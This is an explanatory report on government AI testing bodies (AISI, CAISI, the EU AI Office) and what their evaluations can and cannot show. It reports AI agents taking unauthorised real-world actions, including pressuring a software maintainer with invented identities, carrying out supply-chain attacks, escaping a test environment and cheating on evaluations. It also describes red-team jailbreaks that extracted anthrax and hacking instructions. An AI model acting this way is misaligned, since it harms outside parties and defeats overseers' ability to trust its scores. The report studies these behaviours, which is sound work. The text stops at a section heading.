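# Should governments build their own AI tests before they regulate AI?

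## Which public bodies test AI, and what does testing before regulating mean?

Since 2023, several governments have opened offices that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Staff check whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether people can keep it under control. Meanwhile, legislatures have debated what the law should require of the companies that build these models. Some politicians and researchers argue that testing should come first, because a government cannot write sensible rules for a technology it cannot measure. Critics reply that waiting leaves the public dependent on the companies' own checks. The dispute is hard to follow, partly because people mean different things by "testing", "their own" and "before".

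### Testing, standards and regulation

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, with a defined way of scoring the result. The AI Safety Institute (2024), a British government office, compared the capabilities of language models (systems that learn from text and produce it) on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. To test behaviour, the institute's partner Apollo Research put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading is illegal and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time. Because this was one invented scenario, the figure does not show how often models would do the same in real use.

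A standard is an agreed written specification of how to measure something, how to carry out a process, or what result a product must reach. Following one is voluntary unless a law gives it force. European law often does so through harmonised standards. If a product follows one, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement.

A testing body is a public office that evaluates AI models, whether or not it can make or enforce rules. A regulator is a public body that can legally set or enforce binding rules. Some public bodies both test and regulate. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). Other regulators have legal powers but don't run such tests. Britain's data protection and communications regulators,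 the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, already cover many of the harms that AI can cause, but a 2024 report for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, found that such regulators often lack the expertise and money to deal with AI. The report, which two of its authors' university department summarised in Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, advised the government to resist calls to turn its testing body into a regulator. On this view, the two roles should stay separate because an independent scientific office can concentrate on research.

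### The main offices

Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, later renamed it, and in July 2026 moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). AISI evaluates frontier models (the most capable of their time), often before release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that AISI "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions. It may soon also write standards. On 1 December 2026, 10 Downing Street promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

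Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) announced in June 2025 that it was becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses CAISI for all periods. The office has no power to compel companies to do anything. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released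 to the public.

The European Union combined testing and regulation in one body, the AI Office. This unit of the European Commission has more than 125 staff and supervises general-purpose AI models (those that can perform many different tasks) under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. Its tasks include developing benchmarks, evaluating models, investigating suspected breaches and demanding corrections, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. Enforcement of the rules for these models began on 2 August 2026.

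Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada each have an AI safety institute. All four belong to an international network that began work in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Australia, the European Union, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations". The group has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it. Members also test models together. Singapore, Japan and the UK led an exercise comparing how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, but the AI Security Institute (2026) does not list it among the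 network's ten members.

### Sunak's question

The best-known statement that testing should come first is a speech that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the developers were testing their models for safety, that they were under pressure to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how a government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Instead, the government would test models itself. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, and a new institute would examine each new type of model.

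Sunak gave two reasons for holding back from regulation. The first was a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle. Better tests would not remove it. The second was that officials did not yet understand the models, an objection that would lapse once testing gave them that understanding. Only the second is a reason to test first and legislate later. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised this argument the same day, in comments collected by the University of Oxford (2023).

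A few days later, the government's founding paper for the institute said the first step was to understand the capabilities and risks of advanced systems, and that this understanding would then inform the regulatory framework. The paper gave no test or date for deciding when the first step was finished. It also warned that evaluations might never fully reveal the limits of a model's capabilities, which makes "once we understand" a difficult condition to meet. Britain still had no comprehensive AI law in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. That can't be blamed entirely on Sunak's reasoning, because the Labour government that followed his promised such a law and did not deliver it.

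### What counts as a government's own evaluation

People who say governments should develop their own evaluations may mean that officials should build the tests, run them, or be able to judge tests that others have built and run. A government can do any one of these without the other two.

Building a test means choosing the danger to measure, writing the tasks and deciding how to score the answers. Britain's AI Safety Institute said its first sets of tests took thousands of hours of staff time. Governments have the clearest reason to build their own tests when the subject is secret, because a good test of whether a model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon draws on knowledge that governments do not share with companies. For other subjects, a government can buy or borrow what it needs. In 2023, for example, the institute studied what language models could do for a novice cyberattacker,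 using a list of the separate tasks in an attack drawn up by experts at Trail of Bits, a private security firm.

A government tests a model independently when its own staff, rather than the developer's, run the test and record the result. The test itself may come from anywhere. In one of its early studies, the British institute took prompts that academic researchers had published to expose stereotypes in image-generating models, ran them on newer models, and found that the bias persisted. Officials need access to the model, above all pre-deployment access, which means using it before the developer releases it. They may also need an altered version. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, because testers can't tell whether a model could answer a dangerous question if it refuses to.

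Being competent to judge a company's test means being able to tell whether the results support the company's conclusion. This includes checking whether the testers measured the right thing and put enough work into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), told the Associated Press that a test of a flight-booking agent may check only whether it booked the right flight, and so miss a serious mistake along the way. A competent reader of the results would ask to see every step.

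Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a profession built on this kind of judgement. Their auditors would verify developers' safety claims with secure access to confidential information, somewhat as accountants verify a company's books. They argue that published results are not enough because these seldom give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. They also want auditors to be able to set their own measures instead of approving those a company has picked, so the auditors' work would include some building as well as judging. People who have never made a test will probably be poor at spotting a weak one, which is a reason for governments to get some experience of building tests, but they need not build every test they rely on.

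### Before what?

The word "before" is as ambiguous as "their own". On the broadest reading, a government should have its evaluations before it passes any rule on AI. Sunak's question suggests this reading because he spoke of laws in general, although existing British laws, such as those on privacy, continued to apply to AI. This reading would delay every new duty, including duties that evaluations would not help governments write.

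A narrower demand is that tests should come before performance standards, which are rules requiring a product to meet a set limit on a specified test. A legislature could accept this and still require companies to publish safety plans without waiting for tests. The demand is almost a logical necessity, because nobody can set a maximum force on a crash dummy's chest without a dummy, a way of crashing the car and an instrument that measures the force.

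Testing before regulating can also mean that officials evaluate a particular model before they block it, restrict it or clear it for sale. Each new model then needs its own test before a decision, whatever laws are already in place. European procedure allows for something like this. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that the AI Office can demand information from a provider and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The law came before the office's tests, but an evaluation can still come before a finding against a company.

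These readings combine with the different meanings of "their own" to give requirements that vary widely. Under the mildest, officials need only be able to judge a developer's test before they restrict that developer's model. The most demanding would have a government build a full set of tests before it passes any law, and that wait has no obvious end because the models keep changing and the tests have to change with them.

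### Four kinds of rule

How much testing a government needs also depends on what it wants to require. AI rules fall roughly into four kinds, though one statute can contain several.

**Disclosure rules** make a company report something, such as its safety plan or an incident, without setting a limit. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training material, and chatbots must tell users that they are not human, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Officials can enforce much of this without testing any models. On 29 August 2026, for example, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published their training summaries. Testing matters when officials want to know whether a report is true. If a company reports that its model gives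 no useful help with weapons, someone has to be able to judge the evaluation behind that statement.

A disclosure rule also has to define whom it covers, and it can use a rough proxy at first. When the British institute chose which models to examine in 2024, it looked partly at the computing power used to train them, and said it hoped to eventually replace such proxies with better estimates of risk.

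**Required processes** make a company take certain steps, such as assessing its model for dangerous abilities or protecting it from theft, without requiring a particular result. The AI Act puts duties of this type on providers of the most advanced models, who must address risks like cyberattacks and loss of control. The company or a contractor does the testing, but the regulator needs enough expertise to tell a serious assessment from a token one. Without it, the rule can become mere paperwork. Brundage and colleagues say their own proposal could also become a "checkbox exercise".

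**Performance standards** depend the most on testing science, and from the earliest stage, because the test is part of the rule. The test must give the same result whoever runs it and track the harm that worries the legislature, and someone must choose the passing score. A government need not build the test itself, but a settled test must exist. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that there was no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Secrecy also creates a problem for AI standards that car standards do not have. The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tune a model to pass, but a company that must meet a legal limit will want to know exactly how officials will measure compliance.

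**Release approval** means that a company cannot put a model on the market until an official agrees. The regulator needs evidence on every model in time to make a decision, and staff who can evaluate that evidence. The government does not have to build or run the tests itself, because the company can supply the evidence, as drug manufacturers do when a medicines regulator reviews their trials. Numerical limits are not strictly required either, since officials can decide case by case. But with fewer fixed limits, decisions depend more on officials' judgement, so it matters more that they can recognise a bad test.

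## How do government testers evaluate a model, and what have they found?

Government testers choose a harm they fear, write tasks that stand in for it, let a model attempt them, and compare its score with that of a person or an older model. Much of what AISI and CAISI published in 2026 concerns hacking, probably in part because hacking is easy to score, since testers can check whether a program got into a machine. The best-documented example is a simulated attack on a company's computer network, which AISI calls The Last Ones.

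### From a feared harm to a list of tasks

AISI works on severe dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people's behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report. After choosing a danger, testers need a risk model, which describes who might do the harm and what they would have to accomplish at each stage. Without one, even a very difficult test can have little to do with the danger.

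AISI began its cyber work by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, partly because nobody in them is watching for intruders. The institute therefore started building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, based on its risk models.

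The Last Ones, one of these ranges, has about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with a way in, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI also keeps a bank of 96 shorter tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) rates the difficulty of those 70 by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten.

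Writing such tasks requires specialists, who keep some of them private so that models can't be trained on them. In PortBench, one of CAISI's unpublished tests, a model rewrites a working program in another programming language.

### Getting hold of the model

Some models are closed, meaning that only the developer can run them. AISI can test these before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI before launch, although it had given access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times.

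Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so testers don't need permission to evaluate one, though they need computers to run it on. To test GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. A mistake in the set-up could have made the model look weaker than it was, so the testers first checked that they could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure.

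Closed models usually have two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters check what goes in and comes out. The developer can switch off the filters for a trusted tester so that the filters don't hide what the model can do.

CAISI used both settings in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2. It measured ability by running the American comparison models with their filters off but their trained refusals in place. It measured safeguards by testing American models as the public gets them. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of government may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (May 2026).

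### When a test reached real people

These permissive conditions carry a risk, as AISI found in July 2026. It was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' filters and left internet access on so that the AI agents could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving one machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

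AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

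The testers also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task by permitted means. The testers had not told the agents to use the internet only for tools, and no system monitored the runs live. AISI has since said that it will justify internet access case by case, monitor tests live and check that each task has a legitimate solution. It also asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review the incident. A testing body therefore needs security staff as well as AI researchers before it tests the strongest models.

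### How much effort the model gets

Elicitation includes choosing a model's tools, instructions and work limit. Testers usually set that limit in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Each attempt at The Last Ones has a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts, because the same model may finish on one and get stuck on the next.

Computing is fairly cheap compared with the staff time needed to build a range, though the costs add up over dozens of models and tests. One full attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 at advertised prices, or about $850 for ten. AISI estimated $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

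Raising the token limit improves some scores a lot and others very little. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger limit added only 0.3 points. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are a minimum estimate of what they can do. The cyber tests also told models whether each answer was right, feedback that a real attacker may or may not have.

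Smaller testing choices also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The two offices set different token limits. CAISI gave models 1 million tokens on its own capture-the-flag tasks, but weighted text that a model reads much less heavily than text it writes. AISI counts every token and allows up to 50 million. A reader can compare models within one office's results, but comparing an AISI score with a CAISI score on a similar task would be a mistake.

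### What happened on The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI published these results six days after Anthropic's announcement.

Scores rose within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, which the April version had never done. Both versions had the same name, so a government that tests a model once, weeks before release, may be measuring a weaker version than the one the company later runs.

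| Model | Results published | Attempts completed | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

*The limit was 100 million tokens per attempt. A dash marks a figure missing from the testers' written results.*

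With ten attempts per model, the difference between three successes and one could easily be luck. The average number of steps is less affected by luck because failed attempts also count towards it. The rise from 16 to 22 steps between two Anthropic models released about two months apart is therefore better evidence of progress than the three completed attacks. These results don't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no defenders.

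### Comparing models with people

To put success rates in context, AISI measures the length of its shorter cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

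Expressing the results as time lets AISI measure a trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new models comparable, which it admits understates what they can do.

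AISI is running out of tasks hard enough for this method. Only six take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even within the token limit, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure. AISI is building harder tests, including some with active defences, but it will have to keep building them as long as the models improve.

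Testers also have to check how a model got its score. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Automatic scoring can miss cheating, so staff need to examine the record of what an agent did as well as check whether it reached the goal.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

Before it stopped publishing its evaluations, CAISI released detailed reports on several Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

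DeepSeek's own figures had shown a smaller gap, putting V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The findings differed mainly because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but it scored 44% against 78% on the unpublished PortBench and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have selected them based on how badly the Chinese model scored.

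To combine the nine scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. The statisticians find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. These scores depend on which tasks the testers include and how much weight they give each subject.

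In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking ability. AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but on longer attacks it matched only the older Opus 4.5. The two offices used different tests and got nearly the same answer, which is better evidence than either result alone.

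CAISI has also tested models on issues other than security. CAISI (2025) measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions when asked about them. Officials can use the results to assess political bias, but not whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

### Testing the safeguards

CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking to test GLM-5.2's refusals. It gave these to the model directly, then again using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The testers picked whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. Other AI models graded the answers for both compliance and useful detail, because a model can appear to cooperate without providing any useful information.

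GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's software, with no stated bad intent. The refusals seem to have depended on how a request sounded. They also offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it on their own computers can remove them. In October 2026 AISI looked at a different protection for open models, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This worked well in biological models, but further training could undo it.

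AISI's red team, the staff who attack a model's safeguards as an adversary would, works with fewer fixed rules. In May 2026 The Star described four of them trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually gave them the instructions after they used their own program to send it thousands of varied prompts. The team also took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice.

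Each approach has a weakness. CAISI can run its fixed list on any model and compare the results, but a determined attacker wouldn't stop at 30 public jailbreaks. A red team acts more like such an attacker, but six hours of work by some of the world's best specialists is hard to turn into a score, and a different team might have needed two hours or twenty.

Testers also look at whether a model breaks rules without anyone trying to make it. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. OpenAI had presented the model as an improvement, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reported about half as many serious warnings as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation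 of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both findings may be right, since a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse in a hacking exercise, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the second.

### Does the model help a person?

Cyber ranges measure what a model can do alone. With biological weapons, the more immediate worry is a person who uses a model to make up for skills they lack. Researchers measure this with an uplift study, in which they randomly assign volunteers to do the same work with either the internet alone or the internet plus a model. Any difference in results beyond chance is the uplift. Because the work has to resemble something dangerous, researchers use harmless substitutes or ask for written plans.

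A well-known early example came from a developer, OpenAI, which in January 2024 published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. They answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and half of each group also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Experts marked the answers out of ten. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is not reassuring about today's models. The study is still a useful guide to the method, though its main problem was that a hundred people were too few to settle whether a small effect was real.

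AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures in biology and chemistry. This comparison is quicker than a trial with volunteers, and testers can repeat it for every new model. But a model that writes a better procedure than an expert might still be little use to a novice who can't carry it out.

AISI has also run large experiments on persuasion, which it published in the journal Science in December 2025. According to The Star, the institute found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. Studies with human participants take time to organise, so the models in them may be out of date when the results appear. Such studies are poorly suited to deciding whether a company can release a model next week, but they can help officials see which dangers deserve attention.

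### Testing together

AISI and CAISI, then under different names, jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with access to both models before release. They published the evaluations in November and December 2024, respectively.

Their most detailed joint result from 2026 is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and days before the company planned to let anyone download it. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious result, which is to run any code the attacker wants. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these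 tasks.

So officials could say, before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, that Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders but could still take over a small, weakly defended network. They could say little else because of how Moonshot hosted the model, which limited the testers to a few evaluations and left ExploitBench as the only basis for their estimate of its overall hacking ability.

The international network of AI institutes has concentrated more on methods. A joint exercise published in July 2025 covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Members met in Seoul a year later to continue work on shared good practice, according to AISI. Such exercises help smaller institutes learn how to run tests, but they are less useful for evaluating a particular model unless the members also get access to it.

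### What the results changed

Government testing has had its clearest effect on security flaws that a developer can repair. In 2025 CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could get past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's own account. AISI's red team also passes its findings to the companies. Its leader, Xander Davies, told the New York Times that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us".

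It is harder to show that government tests affect release decisions. Anthropic chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its leap in capabilities, and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive work. AISI had tested the model before that limited release, but Anthropic also had its own evaluations, so AISI's results may not have affected the decision. OpenAI tightened its security after judging that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, a threshold from the company's own safety policy.

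A system card may mention an outside finding but give readers little detail about it. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that an external partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside the environment. The company rated the incident low severity.

Governments have also used the results to warn others. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on protecting their computers. After the Mythos Preview results, AISI urged businesses to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs, and directed them to the centre's advice. Defenders can also use AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking to judge roughly how long they have before attackers can download similar abilities without the safeguards.

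Outsiders can see no effect from much of the testing. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which suggests that developers were cooperating regularly. But that total does not show how many models CAISI tested, since one model can go through several evaluations. It also does not show how thorough each test was, how often testers found something serious, or whether any developer changed a model or delayed a release as a result. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. CAISI could still have published the number of models, the dangers it tested for and the number of problems that developers fixed, none of which would help an attacker.

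## What can a government test not show?

Even if CAISI published all its results, readers would still have to judge how much each one proves. If a model takes over a simulated network, the test proves that it can. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too soon or set a broken task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds, meaning that a system can do at least what it did in the test. Governments usually want to know that a model cannot or will not do something dangerous, which is much harder to show.

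### Stopping the model too soon

AISI has measured how much its own token limits caused its tests to understate models' abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, compared results at limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. At the lower limit, the strongest models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours. At the higher limit, models of the same generation had the same chance of completing tasks that take an expert about 14 hours.

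A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that worry governments. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, on a limit below 30 million tokens, so a testing body that stopped at 20 million would have reported that no model could finish it.

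This complicates writing a limit into law. Suppose a rule covered any model that could complete an eight-hour hacking task. Today's strongest models would fall outside the rule if tested with 2.5 million tokens and inside it if tested with 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report a curve showing ability at each level of computing, instead of a single score. That would be more accurate, but a regulator would still have to pick the point on the curve that counts. The choice depends on how much an attacker would spend, which a test of the model can't show.

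Refusals also distort scores. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows. Government testers can partly avoid this problem if the developer switches off its filters for them, but outsiders checking the government's result usually can't avoid it.

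### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

A chatbot test usually ends with an answer that someone can mark. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and each one can change a record, send a message or spend money. This is why Kapoor warned that a correctly booked flight can hide a serious mistake made along the way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), co-written by AISI staff, argues that testers should read the whole record of what an agent did, because a pass-or-fail score leaves out nearly all of it.

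*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) gives an example from a simulated airline. A customer asked to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The agent opened the wrong booking, saw that a flight on it had already landed, and handed the customer to a human colleague on the grounds that the trip had begun. The agent got full marks without ever looking at the right booking, because passing on the request happened to be an acceptable outcome.

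A test can also score an agent too low. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a GPT-5 agent that took both actions the scorers required, including sending a delayed passenger a $150 certificate. It still scored zero because it had read the airline's ambiguous policy as requiring a flight change first, so the final database didn't match the scorers' version.

Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline to find out how common such problems are. In this widely used test, an agent helps simulated customers and looks up bookings while following a written policy. They searched for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, and checked them by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions and eight had errors in the database or the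 grading.

The researchers measured reliability as the chance of getting a task right five times out of five. Across 13 models, the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% once they removed the faulty tasks. This implies that models almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row, so the results on half of the test reflected flaws in the tasks rather than the models' reliability. A government that used a popular test without checking it would inherit its flaws.

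### Scores that models did not earn

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Some models searched the internet for published solutions. Others attacked the machine they were running on or probed the scoring software for the answer. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear tendency for stronger models to cheat more, and suspects that how a developer trains a model matters as much as the model's ability.

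Cheating can raise scores a lot. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models on a set of public hacking challenges without telling them not to cheat. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. For some models, the overall pass rate was up to five times the rate without signs of cheating. These gaps are probably close to a worst case, because many testers tell models not to cheat and AISI checks records by hand before it publishes a score.

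Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. If a model passes by finding the answer in a blog post about the test, officials learn nothing about how it would do against a network that no one has written up. Someone might object that such a pass should still count, since real criminals also look things up and take shortcuts. The objection has some force when the shortcut is itself an attack. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown real hacking ability, though not the ability the testers set out to measure.

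Asking a model about its cheating doesn't solve the problem. When AISI did this, models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, and sometimes showed a model considering whether an action would be cheating and then going ahead. AISI uses another AI model to search the records, and its staff review them by hand. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has got into its published results. But AISI can only know about the cheating its review found, and the review takes time that testers may not have before a release.

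### Models that recognise a test

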